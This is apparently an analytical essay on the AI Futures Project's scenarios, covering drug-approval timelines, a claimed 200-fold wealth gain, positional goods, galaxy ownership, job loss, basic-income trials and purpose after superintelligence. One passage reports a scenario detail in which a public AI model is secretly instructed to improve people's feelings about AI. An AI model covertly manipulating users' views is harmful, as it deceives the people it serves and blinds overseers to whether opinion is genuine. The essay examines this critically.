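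In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain finishes Safer-4 in April 2028 and the cures arrive during 2029. That leaves at most 20 months to discover, test, approve and manufacture them, so Kokotajlo and colleagues must be assuming that the later steps speed up along with discovery. The Covid vaccines are the best precedent. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, the first volunteer received it in March, and the US regulator authorised it in December. Testing took up most of the eleven months between design and authorisation, even though Moderna overlapped its trial phases and started manufacturing before it knew whether the vaccine worked. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days. Delivery then took longer than the trials. A year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received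 a dose.

So 20 months is believable for a treatment that shows its effect within weeks, if regulators act as they did in 2020, but not for a drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy 55-year-olds, unless doctors accept other evidence that it will work. An accurate simulation of the human body could be that evidence. Regulators would want it to predict the results of many real trials before they let it replace any, and those trials would take time as well. Alexander has a similar hope for politics under Plan A, where AI forecasters earn enough trust that voters and politicians act on their advice.

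His date for cancer allows more time. Plan A already has 60 million fast AI agents at work in 2033, and billions of AIs at the level of top human experts from 2035. But cancer is hundreds of diseases, and doctors usually speak of a cure only after about five years without a relapse. A patient who first takes a drug in 2033 reaches that point in 2038. By 2035 people could have a set of drugs that make most tumours disappear, since doctors can see that within months, but they would learn only later how many patients had been cured.

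Plan A also adds a delay. Alexander points out that somebody could turn the technology behind cancer cures into biological weapons, so the participating countries keep AI-driven industry inside special economic zones, where they all watch each other's factories. He adds that the zones also keep 200-storey nano-assembly plants away from people's homes. This seems a sensible tradeoff, but it means drug factories have to go where inspectors can reach them.

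### What a 200-fold gain means

The AI Futures Project claims in a footnote that the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold in the 2030s. The footnote contained an error. A reader who commented on the project's announcement quoted it as "200x orders of magnitude", which would mean multiplying by a one followed by 200 zeros. The intended claim is that world output becomes 200 times as large while population hardly grows.

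Output has to grow by about 70% a year for ten years to reach that figure, doubling roughly every 16 months. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects growth of 30 to 60% a year, which would multiply output by between 14 and 110 over the decade. RAND, the US research institute, estimates much slower growth. It compared a world where AI only assists people with one where AI replaces human workers completely, and treats the second as an upper bound on the economic gains. Output in the second world grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. If output in the first grows at 2% a year, output in the second doesn't quite double in a decade.

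Both RAND and the AI Futures Project assume that machines can do all the work, so the gap between two-fold and 200-fold probably comes from how fast the machines multiply. RAND starts from established growth theory. In Plan A, robots build the factories that build more robots, and the number of robots quadruples each year up to the cap.

Some of the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* doubt that a developed economy can sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has and because energy, chips and the time it takes to build data centres limit growth. The physical limits are a better argument than the lack of precedent, since AI that can do all human work would be unprecedented too. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader who has spent a lot of time in industrial environments says that even folding sheet metal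 is a brutally hard problem for machine learning, and that permits and raw materials would hold up a factory that could build itself. The project replies that companies close to automating AI research are probably close to reliable robots as well, which is the inference the reader disputes. If the reader is right, the growth may still come, but a five-year delay would push most of it out of the 2030s.

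Even if the 200-fold figure is right, some of that output would be robots, chips and power stations, which people don't consume. If investment rose from a quarter of world output to three quarters, consumption would grow 67-fold.

The value of consumption also falls off as people get more of it. Economists often assume that a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of what they consume:

u = ln(c)

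On this assumption, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, whether it takes someone from $1,000 a year to $2,000 or from $5 million to $10 million. A 200-fold increase, which takes a person from $50,000 a year to $10 million, is 7.6 doublings. The step from $1,000 to $50,000, which separates some of the poorest people in the world from a comfortable American, is 5.6. The gain is therefore somewhat larger than the difference between those two lives, but it doesn't make life anywhere near 200 times as good. How many times better life becomes depends on the income at which wellbeing counts as zero. If that is $500 a year, wellbeing rises from 4.6 to 9.9 on a natural log scale, slightly more than doubling. If it is $5,000, wellbeing more than triples.

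This curve fits survey data fairly well over the incomes people have now. On a scale from 0 to 10, people in very poor countries rate their lives at around 4 and people in the richest at around 7, or about half a point per doubling of income. At that rate, 7.6 more doublings would add nearly four points, which would take someone who starts at 7 past the top of the scale. The curve therefore has to flatten somewhere, but there is no data from a country with an average income of $10 million to show where.

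Then there is the "real" in "real wealth". Statisticians correct for price changes by working out what a fixed set of goods would cost at different dates, and when some prices collapse, the answer depends heavily on which set they pick. Take a person who spends $50 on computing and $50 on rent. Computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper, rent stays the same, and the person goes on spending $50 on each. Here are three ways to say how much richer this person is:

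| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price the old purchases at new prices | $100 ÷ $50.05 | 2 times richer |
| Price the new purchases at old prices | $50,050 ÷ $100 | 500 times richer |
| Take the geometric mean of the two, as many statistical agencies do | √(2 × 500) | 32 times richer |

The person still lives in the same flat. New goods make it even harder to measure how much richer people have become, because a cure that nobody sold in 2030 has no 2030 price. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics would probably cure today. No price index can measure how much richer than Rothschild that makes an ordinary patient. Kokotajlo's remark that everyone who wants a nice home has one is therefore a better guide to life in Plan A than the figure of 200.

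### The Manhattan penthouse

Growth doesn't remove the reason rent stays high in that example. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished ordinary material goods from positional goods, which stay scarce however rich a society becomes because one person's having them means that others do not. Some are physically scarce, such as a house on a particular stretch of coast. Others lose their value as more people get them. A degree helps an applicant stand out only while most other applicants lack one, and a quiet road stops being quiet once everybody drives on it. Hirsch compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

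Status works the same way. It is a person's rank in the eyes of others, so when one person moves up, someone else moves down. The general level of respect in a society can rise or fall, but most people can't be in the top tenth.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account of 2029, everybody has "enough", while penthouses in Manhattan move even further out of the average person's reach. This can happen if the top bidders' wealth grows faster than typical incomes. Suppose a penthouse sells for $20 million, which is 400 times a typical income of $50,000. If everyone's money grows 200-fold, the price rises 200-fold too, and the same person buys it. But if the top bidders held AI shares and became 1,000 times richer, the price would be $20 billion. That is 2,000 times the typical income, now $10 million, so the penthouse would be five times further out of the typical person's reach than before.

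Robots can relieve some of this scarcity. Planning rules are a large part of why homes in New York are scarce, and if the city relaxed them, robots could build thousands of new towers. That would help people who want to live near Central Park, but not those who want to live in the tallest building overlooking it. As other goods get cheaper, people can bid more for the few that remain scarce. This has already happened to a milder degree in rich countries, where families spent more on homes in desirable neighbourhoods as food took up a smaller share of their budgets.

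### Investors and the people above them

In 2029, the investors who can afford the penthouses become much richer than everyone else. Many people become billionaires, and the existing billionaires become trillionaires. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that such a ranking by wealth might then last indefinitely. Today people can move up by working or starting a business, but after superintelligence, AIs do both. AIs also give everybody equally good investment advice, so everyone's wealth grows at the same rate. A person who began with ten times as much as a neighbour will always have ten times as much. The gaps may also widen in the years just before superintelligence, as shares in AI companies soar.

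The ranking freezes only if people also save the same fraction of what they earn. An heir who spends the returns falls behind one who saves them. State payments also affect how much the ranking matters. Someone with $100,000 in 2030, whose savings grew 200-fold along with the economy, would have $20 million in 2040. That is two years of Plan A's dividend, so the old differences between ordinary American households would soon stop mattering much. Someone with $1 billion would have $200 billion, or 20,000 years of the dividend, so differences at that level would last. The basic income in the slowdown ending is probably far smaller, so differences between much smaller fortunes would last there too.

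Kokotajlo and colleagues add that even trillionaires will always rank below the few people who control the AIs. Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* explains why with an imaginary seizure of Raytheon, the American missile maker. Some shares change owners in a government database. The next day, the company's board consists of generals and members of Congress, and the AI that runs the company keeps building missiles, because it is aligned and does as it's told. Private owners could stop this only if they had weapons of their own, and Borretti doubts that a state would let them have any. On this view, money can't buy the highest rank even in a benign ending, and everyone else keeps their fortune only as long as the people at the top choose not to take it.

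### The galaxies in Plan A's epilogue

Plan A's argument about permanent wealth concerns space. Superintelligence in 2040 makes it possible to send probes to other stars, and someone has to decide who owns what they find. The AI Futures Project covers this in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander says the writers kept it out of the main text because they feared that discussing which auction to use for galaxies would put off Washington policymakers.

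In the epilogue, delegates with superintelligent advisers negotiate a treaty that sets out universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, and gives everyone a claim on distant resources, which they may sell. The reachable part of the universe contains about as much ordinary matter as 20 billion Milky Ways, so an equal split would give each person two or three galaxies' worth. The supplement suggests that every probe might carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence to stop colonists from taking what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* supports this idea because, at such distances, a government would be too late to punish a theft and has to prevent it.

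Because people can trade their claims for assets on Earth, the wealthy end up with most of the galaxies. The LessWrong post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to this outcome but to little else in Plan A. Its writer ranks Plan A among the best 5% of plausible futures and would be grateful for it, but rejects the idea that a permanent underclass is acceptable, even one that is rich by 2026 standards.

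Its main premise is that more resources allow a longer life. Luxuries lose their appeal quickly, as the logarithmic curve suggests, but thinking uses up negentropy, which is roughly energy in a usable form. If people live as long as their resources allow, perhaps as minds running on computers, someone with 1,000 galaxies would live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. That difference would result from how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AI arrived.

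The premise is right about proportions, but the quantities weaken it. Over its lifetime the Sun gives off enough energy to run a 20-watt human brain for about 10³⁵ years, and a galaxy has roughly a hundred billion stars. Nobody with a mind like a present-day person's could use up the energy of even one star. The inequality matters to people who want vastly larger minds or huge numbers of copies of themselves, and to those, such as some utilitarians, who want to fill their share of the universe with as much happiness as possible.

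The post's next premise is that people in rich societies still die of poverty. They no longer starve, but they ration medicine, lose their homes and leave illnesses untreated. The writer expects the poor of the far future to suffer in new, milder ways that more resources would prevent. The pattern is plausible, though it's hard to say what somebody with a whole galaxy couldn't afford.

The post cites Russia's voucher privatisation as historical evidence, since it also distributed assets broadly and then let people sell them freely. But many Russians sold because they needed the cash, and an American who receives $10 million a year doesn't. People outside the US are closer to the Russian case. If American payments are still 100 times as large as foreign ones in 2040, an American could offer someone abroad ten years of that person's payments for a galaxy, at a cost of about five weeks of their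 own. Many people would accept, since the galaxy is of no use to them for millions of years.

The strongest premise concerns the present, and it would hold even if nobody ever reached another galaxy. If people believe that everyone's share will be fixed when AI arrives, it makes sense for them to grab as much as possible first. They will take reckless risks and fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. The writer already sees signs of this in the popular jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass". The AI Futures Project's supplement contains a similar warning, that people who expect to divide the future by bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for position. The epilogue includes a plan to reward better behaviour by reserving 10% of resources for people who acted altruistically. The writer doubts that this would work, because frightened people accumulate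 wealth and anyone could fake altruism to meet whatever test the judges set.

### Unsellable shares and later rounds

The post proposes making the shares impossible to sell, pawn or lease. US law already does this for Social Security benefits and most pension rights, and many countries ban organ sales. The AI Futures Project's supplement considers a milder restriction, a waiting period before people may sell, which it calls somewhat paternalistic. A ban would block some trades that both sides want, but the post argues that people may not sell themselves into slavery either, however willingly, and that a share determining how long a person lives is similar.

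The writer's other proposal is to leave most of space unallocated. People would divide up everything within 1,000 light-years now, and some later competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. A looser version in the supplement would distribute 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Using several rounds would let people correct mistakes made in earlier ones.

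The two schedules differ far more than they seem to. A sphere of 1,000 light-years around the Sun contains no other galaxy and perhaps ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. The rest of the reachable universe would take millions of further rounds, which leaves the ownership of nearly everything undecided and gives people today little reason to scramble. But the expansion of the universe constantly carries distant galaxies out of reach, so probes would have to leave long before anyone knew who owned their destinations.

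One reader also pointed out that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves or by raising many children who share their aims. The writer replied that the rules could count clones as one person, and that forcing one's aims on children would probably violate the epilogue's universal rights. Another reader expected most people who enhance their minds to be good stewards of whatever they own, and asked what society should do about those who refuse enhancement for a million years.

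A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement disputes the idea that the rich would buy everything. If everyone receives one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, buyers have only Earth's wealth to pay for an immense amount of new property. Buying all the claims for around $500 trillion, the value of everything people own today, would mean paying about $25,000 per galaxy. The commenter concludes that there isn't enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. That holds if owners ask for what a galaxy is worth in the long run, but not if they sell for whatever would noticeably improve their lives this year, as the Russians did.

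The same commenter is more worried about people who keep their shares. Many people hold strict religious or political beliefs, and some would use their galaxies to make those beliefs permanent. A supporter of the epilogue answered that the rules against slavery and torture could include a right to leave, that live-and-let-live agreements have worked better than the religious wars they replaced, and that no dogma would stay the same for more than a few thousand years. A third participant objected that a dogma could now last longer, because a believer might tell an aligned AI to keep them faithful, and others would do the same to show their loyalty. The past is not reassuring here, because nobody then had an adviser that could hold them to a promise for ever.

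A member of the project's team replied that the epilogue's details illustrate what a good settlement might look like, and that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to AIs that are good enough at philosophy. The team member agreed that AIs may not acquire that skill by default and wished the group had written more about it. *On Owning Galaxies* goes further and rejects the premise of the debate, calling it a failure of imagination to suppose that today's shares and property titles would survive superintelligence and convert into moons and galaxies. If that is right, the epilogue's allocation won't happen in either form, but its effect on how people behave now depends only on whether they believe in it.

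### Whether inequality matters once everyone has enough

The case for not minding inequality is that the harm of poverty comes from going without. A healthy person with a good home and $10 million a year loses nothing when a stranger acquires a thousand galaxies. Providing that much is also easy if growth is fast enough. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* includes a calculation in which only American billionaires get rich from AI and give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. After 16 doublings of that wealth, the gift comes to $500,000 for every person on Earth. At the pace of Plan A's economy, those doublings would take about 21 years. The blogger thezvi, discussing a possible bargain with China, is "100% fine with trading away half the lightcone" (the lightcone is the part of the universe that people could ever reach), but allows that others may not be.

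A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* makes the opposing case that "property is power." Past a certain point, the commenter argues, inequality keeps growing because those who have more use it to take from those who have less. They can do this legally by paying for laws that impose new fees on everyone, which fall hardest on the poor. The commenter accepts that everyone has enough today but denies that they will keep it, an objection that doesn't depend on envy or the value of a penthouse.

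That makes it the better argument, because the case for not minding works only if the $10 million keeps arriving. According to the post, large-scale redistribution will stay politically impossible, which is why both of its remedies avoid it. That may be too pessimistic. People tolerate great fortunes partly because they see them as a reward for work or talent, and partly because they hope to make one themselves, and neither reason applies in an economy where AIs do everything. But if voters change their minds about inequality after the last jobs have gone, they will no longer be able to press for change by striking.

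## Work and how people spend their days

In the slowdown ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, factories hire heavily just before most jobs disappear. By May 2028 robots match human dexterity in most movements, but they are scarce and the Pentagon gets the first ones. So factories run day and night with new recruits, many of whom are building the robots that will replace them. AIs watch each worker through a camera and explain exactly how to install each part.

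By 2029 some people hold "makeshift government jobs" and others live on the basic income. The government mostly leaves them to manage the change themselves. Many settle into consumerism and are "happy enough", while others take up religion or a simpler way of life. Most can ask a superintelligent adviser on their phone about their plans.

In Plan A, only 8% of Americans have jobs in 2036 and 2037, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. About 60% of American adults had a job in 2025, so roughly six in every seven jobs disappear in a little over ten years. If the 8% refers to adults, some 22 million people still work, slightly fewer than American governments employ today. Office workers lose their jobs first, because AIs can do desk work before there are enough robots to do physical work.

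The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls people who expect demand for labour to collapse within a few years "the alarmed". It says the view is popular among technology executives and investors, and that many economists take it seriously.

Kokotajlo expects people to welcome the wealth, but when Luisa Rodriguez asks whether they will enjoy living through all this, he says "Oh, no" and predicts that it will be "very bewildering and scary". He expects today's political factions to be destroyed and rebuilt, and many ideologies to give way to new ones, often based on ideas that AIs discovered. People will still think at their usual speed, which slows social change, but they'll talk all day to assistants that think 100 times faster. He says the result could be very good or very bad, depending on policy.

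His remedy for job loss has two parts. The dividend replaces people's economic power, and AI tools that keep voters well informed protect their political power. Neither gives people something to do. New Work New Culture, a website devoted to the ideas of the philosopher Frithjof Bergmann, criticises Plan A on this point. It welcomes the dividend but points out that money and free time don't by themselves provide workshops or places to learn. It calls for public money to go into these and into local production as well.

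### Why anyone would still have a job

Some people can still have work even if machines are better at everything. The economist Daniel Susskind explains why in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, using the footballer Lionel Messi as an example. Even if Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he should spend his working hours on football, which pays far more, and leave the knitting to slower knitters. This principle, called comparative advantage, also applies to machines as long as there aren't enough of them to do everything.

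It doesn't guarantee a decent wage, because the cost of the machine still limits what an employer will pay:

highest wage = hourly cost of the machine ÷ how many times faster it works

If a robot costs $2 an hour and folds laundry four times as fast as a person, the person can't earn more than 50 cents an hour folding laundry. People do best at tasks where the machine's advantage is smallest, but their wages still fall as machines get cheaper. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same point about the whole economy. AI that can fully replace a worker is equivalent to a huge increase in the number of workers, and each additional worker adds less when there are too few buildings and machines. In a textbook model where capital receives a third of income, wages fall by more than half if the workforce, including AIs, grows 100-fold and capital only ten-fold. Better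 technology could make up for this, but only if it more than doubled productivity.

In Plan A, a robot permit of $200,000 a year, spread over 8,000 working hours, adds $25 to the robot's hourly cost, so a person who works half as fast as the robot could still earn at least $12.50 an hour. But hardly anyone would want the job, because by 2036 every American adult receives more than $1 million a year. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, another $50,000 is worth about as much to them as $2,500 is to someone living on $50,000, and few people would spend a year doing work they dislike for $2,500. The 8% who still have jobs must therefore be very well paid or like what they do.

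Some jobs would last because customers want a person to do them. Chess is the best-known case. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he hoped that people and computers playing together would beat computers alone. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained for a day and then beat the best existing program over 100 games without losing one, and Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds anything. Yet spectators still want to see how far a human mind can go, and by the end of 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since 1972.

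This is encouraging for chess but less so for employment, because millions of people play chess and very few make a living from it. Spectators mostly want to watch the best players, so a handful can satisfy all of them. Care creates more jobs, because each nurse can sit with only a few patients. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (TAI means transformative AI), has a category for jobs that depend on empathy or human connection. It separates the ones people can do online, such as therapy, from those that mostly need somebody in the room. The online jobs look less secure, because a client on a video call may not be able to tell a therapist from an AI. These jobs therefore depend on clients caring about the difference and on someone enforcing honest labels.

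Other jobs would last because people think a human ought to do them. Susskind calls these "moral limits", meaning tasks that call for moral judgement. Sentencing a criminal is an obvious candidate. The law can also protect a job for other reasons. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, so it still has petrol station attendants, while most of the US lost them decades ago. Legal protection is stronger than customer preference because it holds even when customers would rather use a machine. It lasts as long as legislators want it to, though some of the people whose jobs it protects may have little left to decide.

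Ownership protects jobs as well. A restaurant owner can go on cooking, or pay a nephew to wait at tables, and an owner with a large dividend can afford to lose money doing so. Custom mostly just delays the loss of jobs. Most large buildings kept their lift operators for decades after automatic lifts became available, but passengers got used to pressing the buttons themselves.

### What a job provides besides pay

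The best-known account of a community without work comes from Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile mill closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied it with a team of researchers in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, although the library had stopped charging for them, and they dropped out of clubs and political groups. When the researchers timed people walking down the main street, the men walked more slowly and stopped more often than the women, who still had households to run. Many of the men could hardly say what they had done between getting up and the midday meal.

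Jahoda later described six things the mill had given people, the most obvious being pay. She thought people get the other five from a job without looking for them, and mostly notice them once they are gone.

| What a job provides | Does a regular payment replace it? |
|---|---|
| Pay | Yes, and in Plan A many times over |
| Structure to the day and week | No |
| Company outside the family | Partly. Money pays for clubs and travel, but friends need to be free too |
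| Aims shared with other people | No |
| Standing in other people's eyes | It depends on who else receives the payment |
| Regular activity | No, though it frees time for it |

For *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Rainer and Liliana Winkelmann followed German men over several years and compared each man's satisfaction with his life when he had a job and when he didn't. Unemployment lowered satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. If that is right, a basic income that replaced the whole wage would reverse only the smaller part of that drop.

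The Marienthal study can't distinguish the effects of losing work from those of losing income, because the villagers lost their wages as well as their jobs. Relief payments came to a fraction of a wage and eventually ran out. People may have stayed at home because they were hungry or their shoes were worn out, rather than because their days lacked structure. To separate the two effects, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same money without one.

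### The same money with and without work

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues tested whether a job improves wellbeing beyond the income it provides. They randomly assigned 745 people in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh to three groups. One group got a job collecting simple information in the camp for about two months, another received weekly cash equal to the job's pay, and a comparison group got only a small fee for answering surveys. Mental wellbeing rose much more among the people with jobs than among those who received cash alone. When the researchers offered the workers a chance to continue for a while without pay, 66% were willing.

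This is the closest anyone has come to testing a basic income against a makeshift job, and the job did better. The setting resembles a good ending in one way, since Bangladesh doesn't let most Rohingya refugees take ordinary jobs and few of their neighbours had regular work either. But people there were extremely bored, so almost any occupation might have helped. The jobs were also rare, so having one may have raised a person's standing in a way it wouldn't if everybody could have one. The work lasted only two months, so its novelty may have mattered too.

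Austria has run a longer experiment in Marienthal itself. In 2020 the regional employment service began offering a paid job to every long-term unemployed resident. Karger and Kuusela (2026) class job guarantees like this one with universal basic income, as broad responses to AI rather than programmes for particular groups. Some participants worked in a carpentry workshop or looked after public gardens. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, partly by randomising who started first among about 60 participants. Those with jobs had higher incomes and did better on the items in Jahoda's list, including structure to their time, contact with others, a sense of shared purpose and social recognition. Their physical health didn't change.

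So the people in makeshift jobs in 2029 may be better off than those who only collect the basic income, even if the pay is the same. But the jobs in both experiments had some use, since somebody wanted the information from the camp and the gardens in Marienthal needed weeding. A gardener in 2029 knows that a robot could do the whole park overnight, and that the government invented the job to keep people occupied. The job would still give the gardener a daily routine and some company. It's harder to see how it would give people a shared aim that they took seriously, and neither experiment tested a job that the worker knew was unnecessary.

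### What people do with money when they can still work

Most cash trials compare people who get money with people who don't, and both groups can take any job they find. The trials measure how much people cut back on work when they can afford to.

The largest American trial of guaranteed income ran from 2020 to 2023. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) reports that people on the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and that their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't get better jobs, and on average they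 didn't invest more in education, though younger recipients may have studied a little more. Their stress fell, but the improvement faded after the first year.

A German trial had more positive results, published in April 2025. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") and the German Institute for Economic Research paid 122 people €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024 and followed 1,580 similar people who got nothing. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had low or middle incomes. Recipients went on working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group. They also slept more, saw more of their friends and reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction.

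The two results are less different than they look. Only 122 people received the German payment, so the researchers would probably have missed a fall as small as the American one. The recipients also had no children or partner at home, and parents have some of the strongest reasons to want time off.

Stockton, California, paid 125 residents $500 a month for two years from 2019. *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports early results of lower unemployment, less debt and better emotional wellbeing. In the first year, the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28% to 40%, while the share in the comparison group rose from 32% to 37%. With so few people, part of that difference could be chance. The result still suggests that $500 a month can pay for the childcare or car repair that lets somebody take a job, but this benefit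 would disappear if there were no jobs to take.

These payments were temporary, and it makes little sense to give up a career for money that will stop in three years. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, with no end date. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the payment had no effect on the share of Alaskans in work, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. But the payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

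Lottery prizes come closer to the sums in Plan A, and chance decides who wins them. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' annual earnings from work fell by a little over 1% of the prize, immediately and lastingly. A person who won $1 million would earn about $11,000 a year less, so most winners kept their jobs. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, it would take about $5.5 million to make someone earning $60,000 stop working. Plan A's dividend would add up to that by about the end of 2037. This is a crude extrapolation, well beyond the prizes most winners received, but it suggests that a large part of the workforce would leave even if AI had not affected their jobs.

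Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed lottery winners 5 to 22 years after their win and found that large prizes still raised life satisfaction, with much smaller effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health. That's good news for the dividend, but most of these winners still had jobs, as did nearly all their friends, so the result may not hold where few people work.

People who lose work involuntarily mostly rest. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013) used American time diaries from 2003 to 2010 to trace where working hours went during the recession. Of every ten hours of paid work people lost, about five went to leisure, mainly sleep and television, and three to housework and other unpaid work at home. Job hunting took less than one, and the rest went to things like childcare, education and health. By the same pattern, someone who used to work 40 hours a week would spend 20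 of those hours on leisure and 12 on work at home. In a benign ending, robots could do the housework, which would leave those 12 hours to fill as well. The pattern could change over time, since people who expect to be back at work in six months may have less reason to learn the cello than people who know they will never return. But after a year or two the men of Marienthal no longer expected to go back to work, and they did less and less.

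### "Happy to be replaced"

Losing a job is among the worst common events for life satisfaction, and money makes up for only part of the harm. Judging by today's unemployed, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) is wrong that people would be "happy to be replaced" in October 2028.

However, today's unemployed live among people who work. Much of what hurts about unemployment could come from being the exception, from having to explain oneself at parties, or from believing that a decent adult earns a living. Nobody would have to explain being jobless if everyone were. Retirement offers some evidence for this, because it is joblessness that society approves of. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans who went from unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, yet their satisfaction rose substantially. People who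 retired from a job showed no such gain. Being called retired instead of unemployed seems to have raised satisfaction by releasing people from a norm they had been breaking.

Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) similarly found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when unemployment in their region was higher or their partner was also out of work. This is weaker evidence than the German study, because people of every kind lose their jobs when a factory closes, but where jobs are plentiful, the unemployed include more people who were already ill or depressed.

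Being without work is also lonely because everyone else is busy. *Time as a Network Good* (Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim, 2014) used daily surveys of Americans and found that unemployed people's mood improves at weekends almost as much as that of people with jobs. Since the unemployed have no work to escape, the likely reason is that their friends and family are free. In an economy without jobs, friends and family are free every day, so a payment no longer has to make up for missing company.

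Stigma can't fully explain why unemployment hurts, though. Most families in Marienthal were out of work together, and the village sank into apathy. Poverty may explain that, but not the Rohingya result, where few people had regular jobs and work still helped far more than the same amount of money. Structure and activity seem to matter even when nobody looks down on people without work. Universal joblessness would probably hurt less than unemployment does now, but people would probably still need scheduled activities with other people. Schools, sports clubs, choirs and volunteer fire brigades provide these without wages, but somebody has to organise them, and the government mostly doesn't in 2029.

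The timing makes the 2028 claim harder to believe. The case for painless joblessness depends on joblessness being normal, and in October 2028 it isn't. Factories have just been hiring, and the basic income that both parties have promised is for people who lose their jobs. Someone laid off that autumn would have neighbours who still work, and would receive a payment that marks them as jobless. Andrew Yang, who ran for US president in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, argues in the Stanford HAI article that paying everybody the same amount reduces the stigma of benefits. Plan A's dividend works that way from the start. A nurse and a laid-off accountant both receive it, so receiving it doesn't show whether someone has a job. Even then, jobs could become another scarce source of status, held only by the 8% who still work.

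Some of this happiness may also come from persuasion. In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public, with instructions to improve people's feelings about AI, and a footnote adds that the public isn't told about the instructions. By October millions of people may have discussed losing their jobs with a persuasive system secretly instructed to make them feel better about it. Some of them would be happy because of the money and free time, but nobody who asked them, including the government, could tell how many had been persuaded to feel that way.

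## Purpose when nothing depends on one's effort

Even people who gladly give up work for good reasons need something to do that seems worth doing. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, this problem arises in 2029. They warn that people could easily become "superconsumers" who spend their lives in an "opium haze" of luxuries and entertainment supplied by AI, and they ask whether civil society should debate the alternatives. The debate stalls over whether to ask Safer-∞, the latest version of the superintelligence, for guidance. Some people object that it could talk humanity into anything, so asking it would amount to letting an AI decide. Others reply that there's little point in having a superintelligence if people won't consult it about their most important problems.

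Kokotajlo and colleagues leave the argument there, calling the adviser on people's phones the "saving grace" for most people. A footnote on the longer run cites Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024). Bostrom, a philosopher who taught at Oxford, is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), about how advanced AI could destroy humanity. In *Deep Utopia* he supposes that advanced AI goes well and asks what people would then have to live for.

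### The case that purpose disappears

Bostrom explains what he means by purpose in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). It is something worthwhile that takes effort over a period of time and draws on a person's abilities. Supporting a family counts, and so do small projects such as getting fit or redecorating a room. All of them seem to be at risk if asking an AI is easier. The worry rests on three premises:

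- *Effort*: a person has a purpose only if their own effort makes a difference to something worthwhile.
- *Replacement*: AI does everything better, so nobody's effort makes a difference any more.
- *Value*: a life without purpose is a poor one.

If all three are true, superintelligence makes everybody's life worse in this respect even when it works as intended. Every human life so far has been shaped by necessities like earning the rent, which Bostrom compares to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape.

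*Deep Utopia*, according to Hammerton's (2024) review, distinguishes two degrees of human redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and in deep redundancy they also make most other effort pointless. Nobody needs to exercise, for example, if tiny robots condition the body during sleep, or to study if an AI can edit knowledge straight into the brain.

Redundancy in 2029 is mostly shallow. Anyone who wants to be fit still has to run, and anyone who wants to speak Italian still has to practise, so the premise that machines can replace human effort is still false for a person's own body and mind. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk to philosophers at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) treats powerful AI as a continuum with no sharp threshold, and redundancy will probably arrive gradually too. Human effort became redundant in a few hobbies in the autumn of 2026, but in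 others that could take decades.

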